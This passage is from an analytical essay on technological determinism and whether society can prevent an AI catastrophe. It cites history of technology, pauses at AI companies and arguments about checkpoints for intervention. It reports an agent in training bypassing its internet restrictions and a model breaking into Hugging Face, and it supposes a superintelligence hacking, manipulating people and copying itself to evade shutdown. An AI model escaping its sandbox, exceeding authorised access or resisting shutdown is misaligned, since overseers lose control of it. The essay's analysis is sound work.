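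On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

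OpenAI stopped work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. But these were pauses by one company, for weeks at a time, after things had gone wrong. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence about the deployment premise more than the building premise, because OpenAI kept the model from the public but had already built it, and it still exists.

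Events at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provide evidence both for and against hard determinism. In February 2026 the company removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The lone mill owner in the child labour debate was in the same position. Yet in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, months after dropping the pledge.

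Companies can evidently pause for short periods. The halt MIRI wants would have to bind every company and country able to build superintelligence, probably for decades. No AI company's pause has tested whether that is possible.

### Whether somebody builds it eventually

A defender of the hard building claim can accept all these cases and say that restraint only delays building the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a version of this argument. As Sandberg reports it, the conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. One of Sandberg's examples is the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and that engineers had mostly built by 1991.

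Sandberg's conjecture sets no deadline, so no case of restraint so far can refute it, and it is almost impossible to test. He reasons that decisions about technology are spread across very many people, and any large group includes outliers. His explanation does not depend on technology having a will or momentum of its own.

His survey also found that no ban had prevented every violation, which is a more serious problem for superintelligence than for most technologies. A few countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaties, and the world has survived. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, everyone dies the first time anyone builds superintelligence. Suppose the chance that somebody breaks a global ban is the same every year. At 1 percent a year, the ban has about a 45 percent chance of lasting 80 years. At 5 percent a year, it has less than a 2 percent chance, and at 0.1 percent,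 about 92 percent. At any constant rate above zero, somebody almost certainly breaks the ban eventually.

Even if every technology were eventually built, catastrophe would not be certain. Sandberg argues that people can still change the order in which technologies arrive, and that the order affects how much harm they do. For instance, he sees no strong reason why people could not have invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, an order that would have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. He favors differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it.

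Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis allows for this, since it applies only to superintelligence built with something like today's techniques and understanding. They suggest that a delay of eighty years might be enough. That would depend on what researchers did with the time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up almost all technical work in favour of it. If somebody will eventually build superintelligence, a ban can prevent catastrophe only if researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe before the ban fails.

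## Nomological determinism and whether technology follows laws

A nomological determinist might claim that a law independent of human will guarantees that somebody will build superintelligence. If that were true, no treaty could prevent it, however many governments signed.

A regularity can last a long time without being a law. A law continues to hold when policies change, and it supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. Suppose a town has grown by 3 percent a year for thirty years. The mayor can use that figure to plan a school, but not to predict what would happen if she stopped issuing building permits. Edison, by contrast, could use Ohm's law to calculate the current through lamps he had not yet built, and the answer would have been the same under any government.

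Laws can have conditions. Water boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure, and its boiling at a lower temperature on a mountain does not violate that law. Similarly, a law about technology may be real and still leave the outcome open if people can change one of its conditions. Bimber's strict test for determinism is that the outcome could not have been otherwise, so it requires a law whose conditions people cannot change.

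### A fixed sequence of inventions

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology advances along "one and only one grand avenue". He held that a society cannot reach the steam-mill without first having the hand-mill, or reach nuclear power before electricity. He limited the claim to the technology of production, and to societies that want to develop it. He admitted he knew of no empirical studies on the question.

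He offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests they are working at a shared frontier of knowledge. Technology also seems to make no great leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he thought technical progress was broadly predictable, and that many scientists would be willing to forecast general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead.

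Heilbroner explained this pattern by two constraints, knowledge and material competence. People can hardly build what nobody understands, and they also need the technical means to build it. For example, an economical steam engine required large iron cylinders cast to a tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. Other industries also had to be able to supply parts and adapt their own products, which took specialised firms and a lot of capital.

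These constraints do behave like laws. If nobody in Britain had been able to cast an accurate cylinder, Watt could not have built his engine, regardless of what Parliament wanted. But they show only that some inventions must come before others. Suppose five inventions all depend on a machine-tool industry but not on one another. Once the industry exists, the five can arrive in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The order would be fixed only if each invention depended on the one before it.

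Prerequisites also do not guarantee that anyone will take the next step. Heilbroner's own example is the system of interchangeable parts, which was introduced in France and then independently in England. It did not catch on in either country because government interest and market demand were too weak. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. He accepted that societies influence where technology advances, and that some hardly pursue invention at all. He also warned against assuming that one machine led to another just because it came first.

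Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply the sequence argument to AI in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses. They conclude that AI agents able to replace workers entirely are inevitable, and that people can only hasten or delay their arrival.

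Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues rely on simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. They also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science.

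Simultaneous discovery shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that a whole society is powerless to prevent an invention. If ten laboratories work independently on a device, each with a 30 percent chance of success within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent. If one gives up, the chance is still about 96 percent. But if new laws cut every laboratory's chance to 1 percent, the chance that any succeeds falls to about 10 percent. Héroult would still have found the process if Hall had given up, but that is not evidence about what would have happened if both their governments had opposed the work.

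Societies with no contact are better evidence, because they shared neither knowledge nor policies. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated agriculture, planned cities, currency and tax bureaucracies, although they had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that Mesoamericans knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys but built no carts. He doubts that a lack of suitable animals explains this, because people could have used wheelbarrows or handcarts. He also mentions a mechanical computer that the ancient Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody built anything similarly complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD, which counts against Heilbroner's claim that technology makes no leaps.

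History gives some support both to the view that technology follows laws and to the view that it does not. Writing and the state arose several times independently, so something made them likely, but knowing about wheels did not automatically lead people to build carts. These cases do not show whether superintelligence is likely to arise, as writing was, or could fail to follow from the knowledge behind it, as the cart sometimes did.

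Barnett and colleagues concede that people have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. They reply that nuclear power had good substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a significant competitive advantage. They therefore claim only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

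Drago objects that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always say that a technology people gave up had no decisive advantage. The criticism is fair if they judge the advantage only in hindsight. They could answer it by specifying in advance what counts as decisive, and AI would presumably qualify.

A bigger problem is that most of their examples of failed restrictions, such as Catholic monarchies' attempts to censor the printing press and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, are about the spread of existing technology, so they are weak evidence that people cannot prevent an invention.

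Governments can also create substitutes. Drago points out that renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, and became competitive after people invested in it and subsidised it. He hopes that AI designed to help workers could similarly become an alternative to AI that replaces them, though he admits this would be difficult.

The recent history of AI can be read as evidence for or against technological determinism. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022. But Drago argues that progress also depended on choices that did not maximise profit. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. If Google and OpenAI had chosen differently, somebody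 else might have built similar systems later, which is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' view. But a delay of ten or twenty years could matter a great deal to anyone trying to make AI safe.

### Exponential growth as a law

Other arguments for inevitability are about the speed of progress. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace them to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

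In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity was inevitable. At that point, accelerating progress would transform human life beyond recognition. Vinge thought people could be more certain that it would happen than how. A decade later he named three mechanisms that would bring it about: the constant acceleration of technology, an "intelligence explosion" driven by superintelligent machines, and competition, because people would do anything to build such machines first.

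The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a more detailed law, the law of accelerating returns. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that each one builds on the last and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole remains exponential. He applies the law to everything from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s.

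Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, objects that progress as a whole may follow an S-curve too, because anything subject to competition eventually meets limits. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

This is hard to settle from data. On the simplest kind of S-curve, the logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where N is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 percent, and at 10 percent, by 10 percent. An exponential therefore fits noisy data from this early stretch almost as well as a logistic curve does.

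The ceiling is also hard to guess. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72 percent of people. According to Fisher and Severini, the figure in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising, though they add that Modis did not present his forecast as strictly scientific.

Whatever its shape, the curve seems to depend on how much people invest. Fisher and Severini cite economic research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If that is right, people must double their research effort every 13 years to keep progress steady, reaching eight times the original effort after 39 years. A government or an industry could decide to stop paying for that increase. Past exponential growth is therefore poor evidence about what would happen under a policy of restraint.

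The best-known measured trend in AI comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a doubling time of 196.5 days over its full series, which begins in 2019, and 88.6 days since 2024. The time horizon grows about 3.6-fold in one year and 13-fold in two at the slower rate, and about 17-fold in one year and 300-fold in two at the faster rate.

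Later figures have not settled which rate to use. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR described a correction that lowered recent models' time-horizon values by up to 20 percent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time. That same month, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. At least one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached that level.

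These measurements give good reason to expect rapid progress in the near future if investment continues. But a law whose rate can more than double explains little unless it specifies what sets the rate. Kurzweil could treat the faster growth since 2024 as the start of a steeper S-curve, but if growth had slowed, he could have said that an old S-curve was levelling off. Because his theory fits both outcomes, it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

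A more promising law would relate AI capability to the chips, money and researchers that people devote to it. Such a law might hold under every policy, but people would still decide how much of each to devote.

### The completion conjecture and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is that people will eventually gain every important basic capability. It is more lawlike than a growth trend in one way, because Bostrom means it to hold under almost any policy. But it has no deadline, so a government cannot use it to work out what a particular treaty would achieve in the next century.

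In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may still contain a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. In one thought experiment, he asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make.

The forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes Bostrom's claim that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing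 things that nearly everyone condemns. Bostrom thinks leaving this condition would take much more preventive policing and global governance.

The hypothesis combines a claim about nature with a claim about society. Physics determines whether there is an easy way to make nuclear weapons, and no policy can change that. But policing and governance would affect whether such a method devastated civilisation. In the notation used earlier, P(C | T, s) is close to 1 only for responses s that leave the default condition in place.

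The "unless" clause therefore makes this conditional inevitability. Someone may reasonably doubt that governments will build institutions strong enough to escape the default condition, or may fear what governments would do with that much power, but these are political judgements that no law of technology supports.

Sandberg's point that the order in which technologies arrive matters, even if people eventually build them all, also applies here. If ways of detecting a destructive project arrive before the means to carry it out, society has a better chance of leaving the default condition in time. Drago similarly argues that tools for cyberattack do not, in principle, have to come before tools for defence.

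*Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to Barnett and colleagues, uses Britain's former colonies to make the similar point that the route to an outcome can matter enormously even if the outcome is fixed. It argues that Britain was too small to run a distant empire forever, so all of its colonies were going to become independent. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

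### Competition and military-economic adaptationism

Vinge's third mechanism and Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim both rely on competition. Dafoe develops the idea into a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. The theory is that economic and military competition pushes societies towards technologies and institutions that make them powerful, even if few people like the result.

This mechanism needs three conditions. Societies must differ in the technologies they use or in how they organise themselves around them. Some of these differences must affect wealth or military strength. Competition must also be intense enough that weaker societies copy the stronger ones, shrink or disappear.

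For example, suppose one group of countries adopts a technology and grows by 3 percent a year, while another refuses it and grows by 1 percent. If the first group starts with 10 percent of their combined output, it will have about 44 percent after a century and 85 percent after two, without anyone in either group changing their mind. A historian who looked only at the end might conclude that the technology was irresistible, even though the second group never adopted it. The theory also implies that societies can continue to differ in ways that have little effect on their power, such as how people dress or worship.

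Dafoe uses traffic as an analogy. Each driver freely decides when to leave home and which road to take, yet the morning jam forms in much the same place every day. An observer will learn about the drivers' choices by interviewing them, but will see a predictable pattern by watching from a helicopter.

This is the basis of his argument about scale. Historians who study one invention over a few years find chance, negotiation and rival designs, as Pinch and Bijker did with the bicycle. Those who study many societies over centuries are more likely to find convergence, because competition has had time to produce it. Drago argues against determinism but provides some support for this. He says that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state because they did not face the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere.

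The argument about scale also limits what the theory can show about AI, because the dispute over the building premise is largely about what a few companies and governments will do over the next few decades, and individual choices matter most at that scale. Selection also works through many competitors over many rounds, whereas humanity as a whole has no such competitors and could go extinct only once. So even if competition reliably spreads technologies that make their owners powerful, it does not follow that competition will lead to a technology that kills everybody.

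Dafoe's pattern is also a conditional law, because it weakens when competition weakens. *Water Above the Ocean* notes that the Amish still exist despite the pressures and incentives of modern life. In a feudal era, it adds, less efficient societies would have been conquered. In the numerical example, if the two groups agreed to limit growth to 1 percent, their shares would remain at 10 and 90 percent. Similarly, no single driver can end a traffic jam by staying at home, but a city may be able to end it by charging everyone to use the road.

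Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity could become more coordinated. He grants that it is not very coordinated at present, but says a more deliberate civilisation could choose its own path through the possible technologies.

Heilbroner similarly concluded in 1967 that technological determinism was a problem of one historical period, in which markets had unleashed technical change but the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology.

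Competition between countries is hard to weaken because a country that restrains itself first may fall behind. Competition therefore discourages the agreements that would reduce it. The best reason to take Dafoe's mechanism seriously is that it explains why a halt might fail in this way without assuming that technology has a will of its own. It also shows what an agreement would need to change.

### From the building premise to the correction premise

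Dafoe's mechanism substantially supports the building premise. If superintelligence is possible and seems likely to bring a decisive advantage, and if states and companies keep competing as they do now, somebody will probably build it. METR's measurements suggest that this could happen soon, and simultaneous discovery suggests that it would not be prevented if one company withdrew. The completion conjecture supports only the weaker claim that somebody will build it eventually.

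None of this establishes the correction premise, that society will fail to notice and repair the problem in time. Heilbroner thought that if we knew a society's technology fifty years ahead, we could infer what skills and supervision it would need, but perhaps not its politics. *Human agency at stake*, another response to Barnett and colleagues, agrees with them that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still decide where, how fast and for whose benefit to deploy it. Bostrom's hypothesis covers correction only in its "unless" clause, as something that could prevent the devastation.

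Competition can discourage companies from repairing dangerous systems, since a company that pauses to do so may lose customers to one that does not. But it can also encourage repair, because few customers want an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Which effect is stronger depends largely on who pays for the harm, which governments can change through liability law.

Rapid progress also leaves less time for correction. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives twelve months after the first warning signs. A government that needs eighteen months to act will be too late, while one that has prepared emergency powers and needs only six will be in time. A law of technological progress could at most predict the twelve months, since how long a government takes to act depends on how well people have prepared.

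## Soft determinism and technology as one strong cause among several

Heilbroner thought that inventions follow a fixed sequence, but he was more cautious about their effects on society. For those he recommended "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James. James had used it for the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Heilbroner used it more loosely, in much the same sense as Smith and Marx later did.

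### What a technology requires and what it leaves open

Heilbroner traced this influence through work. The hand-mill, which he used to represent late medieval technology, needed craftsmen with some skill, who could work at home or in a small workshop and vary their hours. The steam-mill needed less skilled workers who came to the factory and kept to the hours when the machinery ran. As production became more intricate, it also needed more elaborate supervision. He called such demands a "profile of requirements".

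The profile does not determine who rules. In the 1960s the Soviet Union called itself socialist, although its industry used much the same technology as capitalist industry. Marx wrote that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist, and Heilbroner remarked that "the industrial manager" would have been closer to the truth. Heilbroner was sure that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but could not say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge of them.

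He also warned against overstating the influence of machines. Engineers had claimed that the typewriter brought women into offices, but the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan pointed out that Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. Society also influences machines, because designers have to consider how educated workers are and how much they cost, and labour-saving machinery finds few buyers where labour is cheap.

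An AI agent has requirements too. To book a business trip, it needs access to somebody's calendar and a means of payment. An agent with no reach would be useless, so the technology itself gives some support to the deployment premise that people will give AI systems enough reach to do catastrophic harm. But the employer, not the technology, decides how much the agent may spend and whether a person must approve each purchase.

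### Technological momentum

Heilbroner's profile describes a society at one time. The historian Thomas Hughes added an account of how the balance between technology and society changes as a technology grows. His main case in *Networks of Power* (1983) was electric power.

When electric power was new, people had real choices about it. Edison built his business on direct current, but the industry later adopted alternating current. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) reports that, with suitable breakthroughs, engineers could probably have made direct current work instead.

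Local politics also shaped the result. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes electricity in London and Chicago in the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with several large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use three different kinds of electricity to make toast, light an office and read at home. This fragmentation came from legislation, not from British engineers or equipment. Since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments, which could not have regulated a system that extended beyond their borders.

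Once a large system is in place, it acquires what Hughes called technological momentum and becomes hard to redirect. Engineers have learned skills useful mainly in that system. Manufacturers have built factories to make its specialised parts, and banks have lent money they will recover only if it keeps running. Professional societies, universities and government agencies grow up around it. Standards persist for similar reasons, and Understanding Society gives the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which has outlasted rival layouts.

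Hughes first used the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical company Farben. In the 1920s its chemists applied techniques from the First World War to making petrol from coal, and by 1931 its plant at Leuna was producing about 100,000 tons a year. Then the Depression ruined the market. In December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply synthetic petrol to Hitler's government. Hughes argued that the company's wish to save the plant helped explain this decision. The plant made refusing the Nazis much more expensive, though it did not force Farben to work with them.

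A technology's momentum can also destroy the alternatives to it. *Momentum*, a short essay on Hughes's theory, gives the example of the private car in the United States. Americans who had cars moved to remote suburbs, and cities dismantled their public transport. Many people now need a car for daily life, including those who would have preferred the trolley.

Unlike Dafoe's military and economic competition, momentum does not require a rival. A power company with a monopoly would still have loans to repay and engineers to employ. But people can overcome momentum. The same essay cites the electricity industry's continued reliance on huge central generators. Renewable energy has since become competitive, after the investment and subsidies that Drago describes. Geels complains in *Transformations of large technical systems* that most studies of such systems stop at the point where the systems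 acquire momentum and neglect how they later change. Historians may therefore have made momentum look more permanent than it is.

### Whether AI is still malleable

The development of advanced AI already has a lot of momentum. According to Stanford figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, private investment in AI had reached $344.7 billion worldwide by 2025, including $285.9 billion in the United States. Investors on this scale have a strong reason to oppose any law that would leave their data centres idle.

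About 83 percent of that money was in the United States, so the US government could do more than any other to change the direction of AI development. But it also has an interest in the industry's success. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the idea of a race with China has tied economic goals to national security, and that this wins American AI companies government support. The American investment total was more than 23 times China's, which suggests a one-sided race, but these figures exclude government spending.

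Momentum may also affect the kinds of AI that companies build. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the 1980s, Hughes says that inventors at large companies mostly make small improvements to a technology whose course is already set. Industry often rejects more radical inventions because they do not fit into existing businesses. If this is true of AI companies, a safer design that needed different hardware and skills would struggle even if nobody opposed it.

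AI is easier to redirect than electric power because AI chips become outdated within years, while a power station can run for decades. Companies therefore have to keep investing to stay at the frontier, and each new round of investment is an opportunity for investors or governments to change course.

AI use probably has less momentum than AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, and if they are right, most could still give it up or change how they use it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside had to give anything up because the public had never used the model. Withdrawing a model that hospitals relied on to schedule operations would be much harder, especially if they had let go the staff who used to do the scheduling.

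So it still seems possible to change how people use AI, but much harder to change whether companies keep building more capable systems. This strengthens the building premise more than the deployment premise. It also means that limits on what AI agents may do will probably be easier to introduce now than after organisations depend on those agents.

### Is soft determinism trivial?

Heilbroner began his essay by granting that machines obviously make history in some sense and just as clearly do not make all of it. If soft determinism is only this claim, it is trivial. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject determinism, think AI will change society and that people's decisions will affect how.

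The same problem can affect arguments against worrying about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that AI could cause human extinction only through human frailty, such as carelessness or malice. It suggests a counterexample in which researchers working separately make reasonable decisions that are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if every possible cause counts as a frailty, the claim is true by definition and gives no guidance on what to do.

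To say something substantive, a soft determinist has to estimate how much the risk changes with the technology and how much with the response to it. The first estimate compares weaker and stronger AI under the same rules, and the second compares different rules for the same AI. Here are invented estimates of the probability of catastrophe from two forecasters, Ana and Ben.

| | Today's AI, loose rules | Today's AI, strict rules | Stronger AI, loose rules | Stronger AI, strict rules |
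|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 1% | 60% | 40% |
| Ben | 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.5% |

Ana and Ben are both soft determinists, but Ana thinks stronger AI adds 58 percentage points to the risk under loose rules, while Ben thinks it adds only 4. They also disagree about how much of the risk strict rules remove with stronger AI. Ana thinks they remove a third of it, and Ben thinks they remove nine-tenths.

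Ana has more reason than Ben to want strict rules for stronger AI, even though she has less faith in rules. By her estimates, strict rules would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, compared with 4.5 by his.

Historians can estimate the effect of different responses by comparing societies that used the same technology, as Hughes did with London and Chicago. This method would not work for human extinction, because there would be no unaffected country to compare. Researchers can compare smaller failures, such as how often AI agents escape from test environments under different companies' safeguards. But it is uncertain how much they can learn about a catastrophe from these failures, so estimates like Ana's and Ben's will depend heavily on judgement.

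The estimates also need to specify a date because, if Hughes is right, strict rules will achieve less once companies, workers and governments have organised themselves around AI.

### Will society intervene in time?

Some people accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but expect society to stop it before it does much harm. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view from popular writing and call it the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". For example, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out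 and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from people misusing AI.

The reconstructed argument runs as follows.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the economy fully, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
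3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions at these checkpoints.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after superintelligence arrives would be much use. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and hack into military networks without anyone granting it access. It could also store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down.

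These doubts follow fairly directly from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. They apply less well to the weaker systems that would probably come first. People might still be able to switch off an AI that was brilliant at hacking but could run only in a few large data centres. The later checkpoints could therefore prevent some disasters, though perhaps not the one MIRI worries about most.

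Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build superintelligence a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop everyone from building it.

Recognizing the danger is difficult because new AI models sometimes have abilities their developers did not predict, and because tools for examining how a model works can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Cooperation is difficult because competing companies have an incentive to play down the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where one of the paper's co-authors works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, but no leading AI company joined the pause. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that there is no good reason to expect these companies to behave responsibly when the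 stakes are higher.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 make that conclusion look somewhat too pessimistic. But OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, whereas companies deciding whether to build superintelligence would have to recognise a danger before it did any damage.

Even if all the premises are true, the argument shows only that people can prevent a catastrophe, while the objection claims that society will intervene in time. Parliament could have let London's electricity companies merge their systems across local boundaries, and Britain's electrical engineers complained that these mostly medieval boundaries should not limit the systems' growth. But the British valued their local governments, and London's supply was still fragmented decades after the first of the laws that Hughes blames. Society had a great deal of influence over the technology, but used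 it to protect local government rather than to improve the electricity supply. Governments could likewise use their influence over AI to protect jobs or gain a military advantage, and do little about the risk of catastrophe.

Having several checkpoints is also less reassuring than it seems, because the same mistake could make people fail at all of them. Suppose there are five checkpoints, and people have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping a dangerous system at each. They will stop it about 97 percent of the time. If there is also a 40 percent chance that they never recognise the danger, and so fail at every checkpoint, the overall chance of stopping the system falls to about 58 percent. Five more checkpoints would raise it only to about 60 percent, whereas cutting the chance of never recognising the danger to 10 percent would raise it to about 87 percent.

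## Unintended consequences and effects that outrun correction

Unintended-consequence accounts try to explain how people could miss every chance to prevent an AI catastrophe that nobody wanted. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner pictured modern societies adrift among effects that nobody had chosen. He thought that people develop each technology for narrow purposes, and that the technologies then interact in ways no person or institution anticipates. Unlike Heilbroner, who claimed that inventions follow one sequence, Winner worried that societies might end up almost anywhere without having decided to go there.

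### Four properties of unintended effects

The phrase "unintended consequence" tends to run together four properties.

- An effect is unintended if nobody was aiming at it.
- It is unforeseen if nobody predicted it.
- It is uncontrolled if nobody can limit it while it is happening.
- It is irreversible if nobody can undo it afterwards.

An effect can have one of these properties without the others. Demolishing a cathedral is irreversible, even if its owners planned it and controlled every explosive charge. *Technology in Society*, a textbook chapter on engineering and its social effects, notes that American cities typically respond to traffic jams by adding lanes, which usually makes the jams worse. That result is unintended but foreseeable.

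In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to anticipate the consequences of what they do. His answers included ignorance, error, and the fact that people can want the immediate result so badly that they never consider what else might follow. For example, a company racing to release an AI model might not ask what will happen when millions of people use it, and so miss consequences that someone could have foreseen.

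Dafoe's examples of unintended effects include the machine gun and barbed wire. American farmers used barbed wire to fence in cattle. In the First World War, the two inventions together made it extremely deadly to attack across open ground, and armies spent years in trenches. No general wanted this stalemate. The Polish banker Jan Bloch had predicted it in the 1890s, but few generals took him seriously.

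Dafoe also mentions the Skolt Sami, reindeer herders in northern Finland who adopted snowmobiles in the 1960s to herd better. The machines made travel and herding much faster, but herders had to pay cash for fuel and repairs, and many families who could not keep up eventually stopped herding.

An AI catastrophe of the kind MIRI describes would resemble the trenches more than the snowmobiles, because it would be unintended but not unforeseen. People have long warned about it, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea that machines might come to dominate humanity to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863.

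So anyone who predicts such a catastrophe has to explain why the warnings would not prevent it. Governments might not believe them, or might believe them but fail to cooperate. The warnings might also be too general to act on, as when an engineer knows that one of a bridge's ten thousand bolts will fail but not which one.

### Bimber and Dafoe on whether unintended effects are determinist

Bimber denied that unintended effects are a form of determinism, because people might have prevented them and because they are not unique to technology. The Skolt Sami might have shared their snowmobiles, or limited their use, if they had known what the machines would do to poorer families. Laws can also have unintended effects without any new technology. After England began taxing houses by the number of their windows in 1696, some owners bricked up windows to pay less, although Parliament had not intended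 to make houses darker.

Dafoe replies that if technology's effects are powerful enough and nobody can foresee them, they amount, in the limit, to hard determinism. People still make choices, but those choices give them no control over the outcome.

Suppose regulators can choose among a hundred sets of rules for a new technology. One set would certainly prevent a catastrophe, the other ninety-nine would certainly fail, and nobody can tell which is which. Bimber is right that the outcome could be otherwise, since it depends entirely on the rules the regulators choose. But as far as the regulators know, the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent whichever set they choose, so the situation looks to them just like hard determinism.

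The difference matters because the regulators could learn more. A study that identified the right set of rules would cut the risk from 99 percent to nearly zero. If a law of history made the catastrophe certain, no set of rules could prevent it. Dafoe's limiting case is therefore a strong argument for research.

People can also sometimes control effects they did not foresee. If the regulators could try one set of rules, see it failing and switch to another before much harm was done, they would eventually find the right one. Unforeseeable effects therefore escape control only if people are also too slow to correct them.

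### Growth faster than correction

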